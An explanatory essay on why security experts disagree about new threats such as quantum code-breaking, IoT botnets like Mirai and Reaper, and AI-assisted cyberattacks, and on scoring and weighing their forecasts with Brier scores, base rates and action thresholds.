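# Why Security Experts Disagree About New Threats and How to Weigh Their Forecasts

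## What security experts disagree about and how forecasts are scored

Security forecasting means judging how likely an attack or failure is, and how much harm it would do, before enough cases have occurred to measure either directly. Companies, governments and individuals rely on these judgments to decide what to repair, replace or leave alone. Experts often disagree, and the people who must act usually cannot check the technical arguments. Some of the disagreement is about the threat itself, but much of it arises because experts answer slightly different questions or use the same words for very different odds.

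Security experts disagree about the threat from quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do certain calculations that ordinary computers cannot finish in any reasonable time. One such calculation would break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. Specialists call a machine able to do this a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC. Nobody has publicly demonstrated one.

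Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, thinks the alarm about quantum computers breaking encryption is misplaced. In the abstract of a talk for the OpenSSL Conference, *Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks* (2025), Gutmann called it "ongoing media hysteria" about a problem that, on all the empirical evidence, does not exist. Filippo Valsorda, in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (2026), urged colleagues to start replacing the vulnerable encryption now, using the new methods as they stand, and to finish by 2029. Valsorda helps maintain the Go programming language's cryptography code and would have to do some of this work too.

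Neither Gutmann nor Valsorda gives a probability, which makes it hard to tell how far apart they are. Gutmann relies heavily on present evidence. In September 2026, on AUSCERT's *Share Today, Save Tomorrow* (2026), an Australian security podcast, Gutmann argued that hardly anything seen in practice suggests today's quantum computers can defeat the encryption now in use. Valsorda could accept that without changing position, because Valsorda is asking about the future: "are you 100% sure a CRQC will NOT exist in 2030?" Valsorda argues that someone outside the field cannot listen to the specialists and still put the chance below 1%. The advice would stand even if "not in our lifetimes" were the most likely outcome.

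Others in this argument do give numbers, or come close. When Gutmann posted draft slides for the talk to a cryptography mailing list, Phillip Hallam-Baker (2024) replied under the talk's title, *Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks*. Hallam-Baker agreed that all quantum computers are physics experiments and that anyone betting on them will probably lose money, and put the chance of a CRQC within a decade at 1% or slightly more. But Hallam-Baker added that the damage would be so great that "we have to take it seriously". Someone who puts the chance at 1% can therefore honestly call the threat either hype or serious. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Google Wants to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography by 2029*, supported the deadline that Google had announced in *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, but did not expect a useful quantum computer anywhere near that year. Schneier supported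 it because the ability to swap encryption methods quickly is worth having anyway.

Intelligence analysts can agree on a phrase without noticing that they mean different odds by it. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls telling a State Department official that this meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had read it as far lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He proposed a short table that tied phrases to numbers ("probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points). Some colleagues objected that this gave language a "bogus precision", and Kent never got the table adopted.

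Four disputes of this sort are worth following closely:

- In the late 1990s experts disagreed over how much would fail when computers that stored years as two digits reached 2000, the Y2K bug, and they have disagreed since over whether the repairs were necessary.
- Researchers have clashed over how much damage an attacker could do with a botnet, a network of infected devices under one attacker's control, made up of household cameras and routers.
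- Cryptographers and physicists dispute when, if ever, a CRQC will exist.
- The newest argument is about how much access to AI systems adds to what attackers can already do.

### What a forecast has to specify

A threat model states who attacks, with what ability, against what target, causing what harm, and by when. If a claim omits any of these, two experts can disagree about it without contradicting each other. "Quantum computers threaten encryption" covers at least two threat models with different timelines. In the first, an attacker records encrypted traffic today and decrypts it later, in as little as a decade, so data sent now is already exposed even though the harm comes later. *Google's Threat model for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schmieg, Kölbl and Endignoux, 2024) treats this as the main reason to act now. In the second, an attacker breaks a key and impersonates a website, which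 can't happen until a working quantum computer exists.

The harm a quantum computer could do depends as much on the target as on when the computer arrives. In *Bitcoin and Quantum Computing*, Neha Narula (2026) puts the chance that the web will fail to upgrade its encryption in time close to zero, but is much less hopeful about Bitcoin, where thousands of independent participants have to agree on a change and then move their coins. The same computer, arriving on the same date, would be a minor problem for the web but could destroy Bitcoin.

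Experts sometimes disagree because they haven't defined what they are counting. In October 2017, researchers warned that a botnet called Reaper had infected "an estimated million organizations". Netscout's *Reaper Madness* put the active botnet at 10,000 to 20,000 devices, with another 2 million that the attackers' scanners had listed as candidates but had not taken over. Reaper's apparent size depended partly on which of these devices people counted.

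Once the question is fixed, a forecaster can start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate that rate, and choosing it is harder than doing the arithmetic. Valsorda mentions the old joke that quantum computers have been ten years away for thirty years. A forecaster whose reference class is past predictions of a CRQC will start from a very low figure. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Valsorda quotes, instead cites nuclear fission research, which disappeared from public view between 1939 and 1940 because it was starting to work. The digital-rights group EFF uses the Y2K bug as a comparison but concedes that it is imperfect. One difference is that everybody knew the Y2K date in advance. None of these classes is obviously wrong, and they lead to different starting estimates.

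Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance, about ten of them happen. *Brier score composition* (Tim van Gelder, 2015) describes how to check calibration by grouping forecasts by stated probability and comparing each group with what happened. Van Gelder adds that a good forecaster also needs resolution, which means giving different forecasts when the real chances differ. Someone who always quotes the base rate may be perfectly calibrated but of little help in deciding which of ten problems to fix first.

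### Scoring two forecasters

In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau noted that people had been arguing for more than half a century about how to verify weather forecasts, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed what is now called the Brier score. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains the usual version for yes/no events. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

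Suppose two forecasters predict whether attackers will use each of five newly published software flaws within a year. Attackers use only the first.

| Flaw | Outcome | Forecaster A | Squared gap | Forecaster B | Squared gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 0.64 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 30% | 0.09 |
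| 5 | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.16 | | 0.042 |

Forecaster A gave every flaw a 20% chance, and one in five did cause trouble, so A's calibration is perfect. B still scores far better because B's forecasts distinguished the flaw that caused trouble from the others. But five events are very few. If attackers had used flaw 4 instead of flaw 1, A's score would still be 0.16 and B's would be 0.202, so B would look like the worse forecaster.

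The score squares the error so that forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but announces q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, and the first is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. Exaggerating a threat or playing it down therefore makes the expected score worse.

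For rare threats, a single outcome barely separates one expert's score from another's. If one expert says 1%, another says 5%, and the event does not happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.0025. That difference is small, even though the choice between 1% and 5% may decide whether protection is worth buying. It would take many similar forecasts to show which expert to trust, and the threats people argue about most do not provide that many.

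### The probability at which protection pays

Suppose protection costs C and would prevent a loss of L. Someone who protects pays C whether or not the attack comes. Someone who does not protect loses L only if it comes, which with probability p is an average loss of p × L. Protection is cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, or when p is greater than C / L, a ratio called the action threshold. If protection costs 1 and the loss would be 20, the threshold is 5%. Meteorologists have long used the same rule. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives an example in which precautions cost a tenth of the loss from bad weather, so the user should act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%.

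L is the loss that protection would *prevent*, so if the protection in the first example stops only half the damage, L falls to 10 and the threshold doubles to 10%.

This calculation changes much of the quantum argument. At Hallam-Baker's 1%, protection is worth buying if it prevents a loss more than a hundred times its cost, which is plausible for a bank and doubtful for a recipe website. Narula does the calculation for Bitcoin, with numbers offered only as an example. A co-author of a Google paper on quantum attacks would not bet against a 10% chance of a CRQC by 2030, and Narula allows a 50% chance that Bitcoin fails to upgrade in time, while calling this very generous to Bitcoin. Multiplying the two gives a 5% chance that Bitcoin no longer works, exactly the threshold in the 1-against-20 case. A reader who doubts either figure can substitute another and see whether the decision changes,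 which is impossible with a dismissal like "bollocks".

The rule minimises the average loss, but some people have good reason to care more about the worst case. David Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, analysed a hazard that strikes on average one day in thirty, where protection costs a tenth of the damage. The warning system with the lowest average monthly loss gave false alarms on 8% of harmless days, while the one that best limited unusually large monthly losses gave false alarms on 23%. An organisation that a single bad month would bankrupt should therefore accept many more false alarms than one that can absorb the loss, even if both have the same forecasts.

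### Why experts might disagree

Experts may disagree because they start from different reference classes when they estimate base rates. If so, their forecasts should move closer together if the sceptic reasons from fission and the worried expert reasons from thirty years of missed predictions. Giving everyone the same starting figure should also narrow the gap, provided they use it. In the expert exercise that *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes, one expert seems to have ignored the baseline and gave a number three times lower.

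The experts may instead have different threat models in mind, in which case the gap should shrink once both answer the same precise question. There is decent evidence that this happens, but also that some disagreement remains. Malcolm Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware with an AI system's help. Everyone saw the same scenario and the same 25% baseline for a group without AI. Some experts still read the question differently, and the researchers dropped two people's answers because they had misunderstood it. Opinions also diverged widely, though only seven people completed every question, so the study is limited evidence about experts in general.

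In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and checked whether one person could consistently hold both. On human extinction, 82% of the pairs were contradictory. The figure was 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships, so most of those pairs were compatible. The disagreement about extinction persists even when the question is precise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and worried participants forecast the same event by the same date. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, and the worried participants' median went from 25% to 20%.

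People often explain these disagreements first by incentives, usually the other side's. If incentives are the cause, people who sell protection, or who win budgets or attention by warning, should give higher estimates than equally informed people who do not. Google calls itself a pioneer in both quantum computing and the encryption meant to resist it, so it has something to gain from urgency. Sceptics have incentives too, and Valsorda remarks that mocking quantum computers can make a person "look smart and contrarian on forums". Some people suspect Google of wanting to destroy Bitcoin, and Narula replies that this could be true and the paper still technically sound. A motive is a reason to check a claim, but it does not show whether the claim is true.

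A fourth possibility is that experts agree about the threat but differ on how bad it would be to be wrong. They would then give the same probability but opposite advice. Cryptographers are an extreme case because they are trained to treat even tiny chances of a successful attack as failures. Valsorda mentions a reviewer who objected, rightly in Valsorda's view, to a design that gave an attacker a 1 in 536,870,912 chance of success after an enormous amount of computation. To someone with that training, a 1% risk is intolerable. Someone who has to pay for the migration may see it differently, and acting early also has risks. Narula warns that a hasty upgrade could lock Bitcoin into a poor choice of signature method.

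These explanations can operate together, and one can disguise another. An expert with something to sell may sincerely prefer the reference class that helps to sell it. That is a reason to pin down the question and the numbers before asking about motives, and it gives anyone facing conflicting advice a sensible order of work:

1. Turn each warning into a claim that someone could check.
2. Find out how often comparable attacks have happened.
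3. Allow for harm that precautions prevented.
4. Ask what each expert counts as progress towards the threat.
5. Split the threat into steps and estimate each.
6. Ask what each expert gains or loses by warning.
7. Score the forecasters where possible, and combine their estimates.
8. Get the opposing experts to agree on a test.
9. Decide what to do before the dispute is settled.

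## Turn each warning into a claim that can be checked: IoT botnets

Experts have argued about botnets of household devices since 2016, which is long enough to see which warnings came true. The devices are mostly routers, security cameras and digital video recorders, which are grouped under the term Internet of Things, or IoT. They stay on all day, their owners rarely look at them, and many were sold with a password that anyone could look up. Someone who controls enough of them can launch a DDoS attack, ordering them all to send traffic to one target until it can no longer respond to real visitors. Some people who warned about these botnets meant that they would grow very large, while others meant that the internet would stop working, and readers often could not tell which.

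### Mirai and the 2016 warning

In *Someone Is Learning How to Take Down the Internet* (13 September 2016), Schneier wrote that somebody had spent the past year or two testing the defences of the companies that keep the internet running. An attack would begin at a certain strength, build up slowly and stop, then resume a week later from the higher level, as if the attacker wanted to find the exact point at which the company failed. The attackers also used three or four methods at once, so the companies had to reveal every defence they had. Schneier's sources were anonymous, so readers could not check any of this. He suspected a large state, and his first guesses were China and Russia.

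Someone who remembered only the title would have expected an attack that took down the internet. Schneier did not say how much of the internet would go down, for how long, by when, or how likely it was.

One week later a botnet called Mirai, which spread by trying factory passwords on internet-connected devices, attacked the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers online crime. Krebs on Security (2017) put the attack at 620 gigabits per second (Gbps), almost twice the largest that Akamai had handled before. Akamai, which sells protection against such attacks, had defended the site for free for years, but it asked Krebs to leave because the attack was causing trouble for paying customers. Google began protecting the site several days later. The same botnet then hit the French hosting company OVH with more than 1 terabit per second (1,000 Gbps). After Mirai's creators published their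 code, dozens of imitators set up their own botnets. On 21 October one of these botnets attacked Dyn, a company whose servers tell browsers where to find a website, and Twitter, Spotify, Reddit and other big sites were unreachable for much of the day.

The warning seemed to come true within six weeks, when Dyn was attacked. The next day, in Schneier on Security's *DDoS Attacks against Dyn* (2016), Schneier admitted that his essay seemed prescient but did not take credit. He guessed that the attack had more to do with the one on Krebs than with the probing, and that China was not behind it. The essay had left the attacker and the harm so open that almost any big attack would fit, so a less careful forecaster could have claimed a success.

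*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) later combined several kinds of data to reconstruct seven months of Mirai's growth. According to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, the study found that Mirai took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000. It peaked at 600,000 in late November 2016 and had shrunk to about 100,000 by the end of February. Dyn first counted tens of millions of internet addresses in the attack, according to Channel Futures' *Dyn*, which is more than sixteen times the number of devices Mirai had at its peak. But addresses don't correspond one-to-one with devices, and ordinary computers that kept retrying failed requests to Dyn probably added to the total.

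### Reaper

In September 2017 researchers at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 found a new botnet, which they named Reaper. Netlab 360's *IoT_reaper* (2017) reports that it borrowed some of Mirai's code but broke in through known flaws in the devices' software instead of guessing passwords. By mid-October it used nine such flaws, one of which its author had added within two days of the flaw becoming public.

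The Israeli security company Check Point issued the warning of a million infected organisations on 19 October. In *A New IoT Botnet Storm is Coming* (2017), it also warned that the botnet "could take down the internet". The next day, Netlab 360 published measurements of just one of the control servers that send commands to the infected devices. That server had about 4,000 devices online at any one moment, about 10,000 active in a day and over 20,000 in a week. About two million more vulnerable devices were queued for infection.

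Journalists mixed up these counts. SiliconANGLE's *New Reaper malware infects 2 million-plus “internet of things” devices* (2017) reported the queued devices as infected. Hackett (2017), in *Meet ‘Reaper’*, reported in Fortune that Check Point estimated more than a million organisations were already affected. The American security company F5 (2017) said Reaper could include over 3.5 million devices. On 31 October, F5 explained that it had found 750,000 devices of the kinds Reaper could break into, and that it thought Reaper's developers could reach 2.75 million more by adding a few dozen other known flaws. F5 did not know how many of the 750,000 were infected.

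The much lower count of 10,000 to 20,000 active devices came from Arbor Networks, Netscout's specialist in DDoS attacks. Arbor's researchers gave three possible reasons why Reaper had not recruited the two million candidates. The scanner might have misidentified them, the system for infecting devices might not have been able to keep up, or the operators might have been holding back on purpose. The reason matters because a scanner error would mean that most of the two million were never available to the attackers, while deliberate restraint would mean that the operators could have recruited them whenever they liked.

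When Krebs on Security asked Check Point where the figure of a million came from, the company said it knew of over 30,000 infected devices. It also had data from a few hundred networks, 60% of which Reaper had scanned, so it assumed that the worldwide numbers were at least ten times higher.

This reasoning has two problems. First, ten times 30,000 is 300,000, and reaching a million takes a factor of 33. Second, and more important, a scan is only an attempt to find a weak device, and even a small botnet can scan almost every network. Suppose 10,000 infected cameras each try one random address every ten seconds, which is slow. Together they try about 86 million addresses a day, or 2% of the 4.3 billion in the internet's older but still common numbering system. A company with 256 addresses would get about five visits a day. A botnet of 10,000 devices or a million could have scanned most of Check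 Point's networks within days, so the 60% figure fits either size.

Check Point's research site has a longer version of *A New IoT Botnet Storm is Coming* (2017), with the same date but a different claim about the million organisations. It describes an estimated million organisations as "scanned with an unknown amount actually infected", and later uses "scanned" where the shorter version uses "affected". Both versions contain the same sentence about taking down the internet.

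| Number | Who gave it | What they counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | Netlab 360 | Infected devices online at one moment, one control server |
| 10,000 | Netlab 360 | Infected devices active in one day, one control server |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | Netscout | Active devices in the whole botnet |
| Over 30,000 | Krebs on Security, quoting Check Point | Infected devices seen scanning for others |
| 750,000 | F5 | Devices of the kinds Reaper could break into |
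| 1 million | Check Point | Organisations that Reaper had scanned, first reported as infected |
| 2 million | Netlab 360, Netscout | Devices the botnet had listed but not taken over |
| 3.5 million | F5 | Devices Reaper could reach with a few dozen more flaws |

The largest number is 875 times the smallest, but the numbers measure different things. The counts of infected devices all lie between 4,000 and about 30,000, and differences in how long each group watched could account for much of the remaining gap. These differences in scope explain nearly all of the dispute over Reaper's size. The word "infected" was still a mistake, and Check Point sold protection against the botnet it was describing.

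The experts also disagreed about what Reaper would do, and agreeing on labels would not have settled that. Krebs thought it "a safe bet" that its operators would have enough firepower for another attack like the one on Dyn. At least one of the two people who wrote F5's analysis thought Reaper might never attack anyone, since an attack would bring the police and reduce the botnet's value. Arbor expected Reaper's operators to rent it out to customers in China who wanted to knock someone offline.

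By 29 October Check Point had examined the malware more closely. Its *IoTroop Botnet* (2017) reported about 4,700 infections on one server, most of them in South Korea, and no attacks. A script on the attackers' server only printed the words "Just Test". Three months later someone attacked several financial companies. Recorded Future's *Mirai-Variant IoT Botnet Used to Target Financial Sector in January 2018* (2018) counted at least 13,000 devices in the first attack, which peaked at 30 Gbps, about a twentieth the size of the attack on Krebs. Recorded Future thought Reaper was possibly involved but could not show it. If it was, Arbor's forecast was the closest.

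### What had come true by 2026

The botnets did get big. Aisuru appeared in late 2024 and had about 500,000 infected machines within a year, according to Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025). The record for the largest attack rose from 4.2 Tbps in October 2024 to 29.7 Tbps in October 2025. That month, Aisuru's operators used it to start a second botnet, Kimwolf, which could infect devices protected by a home network. In November, an attack by the two botnets reached 31.4 Tbps, about fifty times the size of the one that had driven Krebs from Akamai. It lasted 35 seconds, according to Paganini's *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare* (2026), and Cloudflare's systems blocked it automatically.

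On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities moved against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two similar botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) put the total at more than three million infected devices across the four. Akamai (2026) estimated one to four million for Aisuru and Kimwolf alone, a wide range that shows botnets are still hard to count. Krebs on Security (2026) had identified a 22-year-old Canadian as one of the people running Kimwolf, and sources named a 15-year-old living in Germany as the other main suspect.

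Check Point's figure of one million was wrong for Reaper in 2017 but would have been a reasonable description of the botnets of 2026. The other half of the warning, that a botnet would take down the internet, has not come true in any lasting sense. The Justice Department mentions victims who lost tens of thousands of dollars, which hurts a small company but is far from a widespread outage. This half is also harder to check because it depends on what counts as taking down the internet. Check Point wrote in its 2017 notice that earlier botnets had already been "essentially taking down the Internet", and if a day without Twitter and Reddit counts, the event had happened a year before the warning.

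Defenders kept pace because, as Schneier had written in the 2016 essay, a DDoS attack is largely a contest of capacity, and the side with more bandwidth wins. Cloudflare's (2026) report on the first half of the year gives its network's capacity as 500 Tbps, about sixteen times the record attack. Much of that capacity can be used at once because infected cameras are spread around the world, so their traffic arrives at many data centres and each handles a share. Data centres in 113 countries dealt with the 29.7 Tbps attack. The defence is also automatic, which matters because an attack that lasts 35 seconds is over before anyone has read the alert.

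On 2 January 2026 the security company Synthient disclosed the weakness Kimwolf was using to spread, which slowed it somewhat. The botnets also compete for the same vulnerable devices, so a new one grows partly at the expense of the others.

It is harder to tell how much the arrests and seizures helped. Cloudflare (2026) counted 251 attacks above 1 Tbps in the third quarter, down from 805 in the second, and suggested that the action against the four botnets might be the reason. But that action came in March, and Cloudflare's first-half figures imply only 130 such attacks in the first quarter. The number therefore rose about sixfold in the quarter after the takedown and fell only in the next one. The remaining operators may have rushed to take over the newly available devices, or the surge may have come from attackers with other tools. The timing doesn't support the simple explanation that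 the police removed the botnets and the attacks stopped.

Sites without this protection are still vulnerable. Cloudflare, which sells it, says that 100 megabits per second is enough to overwhelm a server or website, and that 100 Gbps can knock most unprotected data centres offline. In the first half of 2026, about 97% of the network attacks it blocked were under 500 megabits per second, but plenty of small sites could not withstand even those. The protection has also made part of the web depend on a few companies, as part of it depended on Dyn in 2016. Cloudflare alone protects more than 20% of the web. An attack that overwhelmed Cloudflare would be far worse than the attack on Dyn, though it is much less likely than it would have been with 2016 defences.

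### Writing the claim

Almost everyone in this story could have avoided some of the confusion by filling in six blanks before arguing. The first five make up the threat model described earlier, and the sixth is the source that will settle the answer. Here is how Check Point's notice fares:

- **Actor.** The notice attributes the botnet to an unnamed operator whose intentions it is too early to guess. That's fair, but a checkable claim has to say whether only Reaper's operator counts or anyone with a botnet.
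- **Ability.** It mentions a million organisations. An organisation with one infected camera then counts the same as one with a thousand, so it would be better to count infected devices that contact a control server on a given day.
- **Target.** "The internet" needs to become a list of websites, companies or countries.
- **Harm threshold.** "Take down" has no size and no duration. The claim needs both, for example half the sites on the list, for 24 hours.
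- **Date.** There isn't one. "The calm before an even more powerful storm" can stay true forever.
- **Source of the answer.** Check Point was the only source for its own figure. Someone else should be able to publish the answer, and the claim should state what happens if two sources disagree.

The harm threshold is usually the hardest part to agree on, and it helps to test a draft on past events before using it on future ones. If the attack on Dyn would have counted, and the sceptic objects that nobody ever denied such attacks could happen, the threshold is too low for this argument. If no past event on the internet comes close to counting, the question may be so extreme that everyone will answer 1% and learn nothing.

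Filling in the blanks also shows that Check Point's single sentence contained several claims. Suppose someone had split it into these three questions on 19 October 2017:

1. Will Reaper have more than 100,000 infected devices on any one day before 19 October 2018, according to two research groups that watch its control servers?
2. Will a botnet made up mainly of household devices launch an attack above 10 Tbps before 19 October 2026, according to the company that defended the target?
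3. Will a DDoS attack make at least half of the world's 100 most visited websites unreachable for 24 hours, in at least ten countries, before 19 October 2026, according to two independent services that track outages?

The answer to the first appears to be no, since the highest published count of infected devices cited here was around 30,000. The answer to the second is clearly yes, by a factor of three, and the answer to the third is no. An expert could have forecast all three correctly in 2017 and sounded like a sceptic or an alarmist depending on which one a journalist asked about.

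Small changes to the questions matter here as well. If the second question had a deadline in 2018, the answer would be "no", because the record was still 4.2 Tbps in October 2024. If the third required only that a few famous sites fail for several hours, Mirai had already caused that in 2016. Someone deciding what to buy may not care about any of the three. A shop would do better to ask how likely an attack is to make its own website unreachable for more than an hour in the next year, because it can compare that probability with its action threshold.

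Differences in scope explain less of the disagreement about consequences than of the disagreement about Reaper's size. Two experts who agreed on the exact wording of the third question in 2017 could still have given very different probabilities if one expected attackers to find new devices faster than companies could add capacity and the other didn't. Both views would have been reasonable. Nine years later, the second expert's view looks more accurate, at least for anyone who can get protection from a large provider.

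### A question with its terms fixed

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site that has since closed, showed how much detail a checkable question needs. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) opened on 19 December 2025 and concerned critical infrastructure in the G20 group of large economies. It would resolve as "yes" only if three conditions all held before 1 July 2026:

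- The attackers had used AI in a substantial way, which included AI-written phishing emails. Credible reporting that called the attack "AI-enabled" or something similar was enough.
- A G20 government, a major security company or a comparable body had attributed the attack to a state or a group with ties to one.
- The attack had measurably disrupted infrastructure in one of 19 named countries. Examples included an outage of at least two hours and losses above $1 million.

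The rules also listed what would not count. The 67 participants made 327 forecasts, and the final crowd forecast was 4%. The event did not happen.

A few invented cases show where the boundaries lay:

| What happens in spring 2026 | Counts? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Russian state group sends AI-written emails and stops a French port for three hours, and Microsoft attributes the attack in May | Yes | It meets all three conditions |
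| A criminal gang uses AI to shut an American hospital for a week | No | The rules exclude criminals without ties to a state |
| A state group uses AI to cut power in Poland | No | Poland is not one of the 19 countries |
| A state group uses AI to copy a phone company's records and disturbs nothing | No | The rules exclude pure espionage |
| A pipeline company shuts its own systems to stop an AI-assisted attack | No | Only the defence caused the disruption |
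| A state group stops a German railway in June and nobody attributes the attack until August | No | The attribution comes after the deadline |

A person worried about AI could cite any of the five excluded cases as evidence. RAND's background note gives a real example. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out roughly 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign with little human help. This was serious, but the answer would still have been "no", because spying that disrupts nothing did not count. A sceptic could correctly cite the same question to show that half a year passed without a state using AI to disrupt a G20 country's infrastructure in the way people had feared.

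The sceptic should be a little careful with that result, because victims often don't see the tools behind the damage, and an attacker might use AI without anyone finding out. The "no" means only that nobody reported a qualifying attack in time. But the worried side has little reason to object to the definition of AI use, which was broad enough to include a phishing email.

Each of RAND's exclusions made the answer easier to settle. Without them, people would have argued over whether some borderline case counted. But the exclusions also make 4% the answer to a narrower question than most readers have in mind. An easy remedy is to ask the same people a second version of the question with one exclusion removed. Suppose an expert says 4% when only attacks by states count and 30% when attacks by criminals count too. That expert disagreed with the alarmists mostly about who would attack. A hospital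 should plan around the 30%, because its patients suffer equally whoever shuts it down.

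## Find out how often comparable attacks have happened

Once a hospital has settled on a precise question, it needs a starting figure, and the natural source is the record of past attacks. The figure depends heavily on which attacks the hospital treats as comparable. To estimate the chance of a hugely damaging cyberattack in the coming year, for example, its managers could reasonably start from data breaches, worms or attacks on power grids.

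Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, fitted a statistical model to ten years of American data breaches, in which personal records were exposed through theft or carelessness. They estimated a 53.6% chance that at least one breach would expose 10 million records or more in the following year. Worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, counted two since 2009 that damaged data and cost at least $1 billion, or around 13% a year. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), by their colleague Matthew van der Merwe, considers an attack that does $100 billion of damage, which nobody has ever carried out.

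| Reference class | What counts as an event | Record | Chance in one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US data breaches | At least 10 million records exposed | Model of 2005–2015 breaches | 54% |
| US data breaches | At least 80 million records exposed | Same model | 10% |
| Worms that damage data | At least $1 billion of damage | Two since 2009 | 13% |
| Cyberattacks on power grids | At least $100 billion of damage | None | 0%, or about 3% by a rule explained below |

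The events in the table differ in severity, which accounts for some of the spread. They could also happen to anyone, while the hospital wants to know its own risk. If a billion-dollar worm disrupted one hospital in twenty, a 13% annual chance of such a worm would give each hospital about a 0.65% annual risk of disruption.

The count of two worms is debatable. Both struck in 2017 and used tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and leaked that April. Counting the leak instead of the worms gives one event in sixteen years, or about 6% a year.

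The cases in a good reference class resemble the new threat in whatever drives the outcome, such as who attacks, how the attack spreads and what the target stands to lose. A narrower class has more similar cases but fewer of them, and with only two worms there is little room to narrow it. It usually helps to try two or three classes and compare each estimate with the action threshold. An insurer that pays out whichever company the worm hits, and has a threshold of 5%, should act whether the estimate is 13% or 6%, so it doesn't need to settle how to count the worms. With a threshold of 10%, it would need to, because only the higher estimate would justify acting.

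### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

WannaCry, which North Korea released in May 2017, encrypted the files on infected computers and demanded a ransom. NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine a month later, also displayed a ransom demand, but it wiped the disk, so victims could not recover their files by paying. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage, with a credible range of $1 billion to $4 billion, and NotPetya about $10 billion.

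The NotPetya figure rests mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, the only study with a published method that Halstead and Righetti found. Eight companies outside Ukraine, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk, had reported a total of $1.8 billion in losses. Crosignani's team compared those companies' customers with similar firms that NotPetya had not affected, and estimated that the customers' profits fell by $7.3 billion. The combined $9.1 billion may be too high because rivals picked up some of the lost sales, or too low because it leaves out companies in Ukraine, which had about three quarters of the infections.

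Halstead and Righetti also made an estimate based on Ukraine's losses, which its finance minister had put at 0.5% of GDP. They divided that figure among Ukraine's infected machines, scaled the loss per machine by income for other countries, and got only $2.6 billion. They trust this estimate less, and the head of Ukraine's cyber police said at the time that all such calculations were rather arbitrary.

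They had even less evidence for WannaCry. Applying NotPetya's cost per machine to WannaCry's 230,000 infections gave them an upper limit of about $4 billion. Their best guess of $1 billion starts from a study that put English hospitals' losses at £6 million. Britain's health department had estimated that the health service lost £92 million. If the rest of the world economy suffered in the same proportion, global losses would be $4.4 billion based on the study and $68 billion based on the department's estimate.

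Damage estimates for older worms are less reliable. At a single congressional hearing in November 2003, witnesses and documents put the damage from the SoBig worm at between $500 million and $30 billion. One source gives more than $1 billion for the Melissa worm, but its creator's plea agreement mentions $80 million. Many of the largest figures came from mi2g, a security firm that kept its model secret and gained publicity from big numbers. The mi2g figures imply that damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of American organisations over the same years shows a 1.6-fold rise.

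Totals for all cybercrime vary even more. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviewed 27 estimates, ranging from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Some differ because they count different things. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from the United Nations' crime research institute, UNICRI, reports that the FBI received complaints of more than $16 billion in losses for 2024, which covers only people who complained to an American agency. It also cites an anti-scam group's estimate that scammers worldwide took more than $442 billion in 2024–25. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (2025) puts the cost of cybercrime at $10.5 trillion for 2025.

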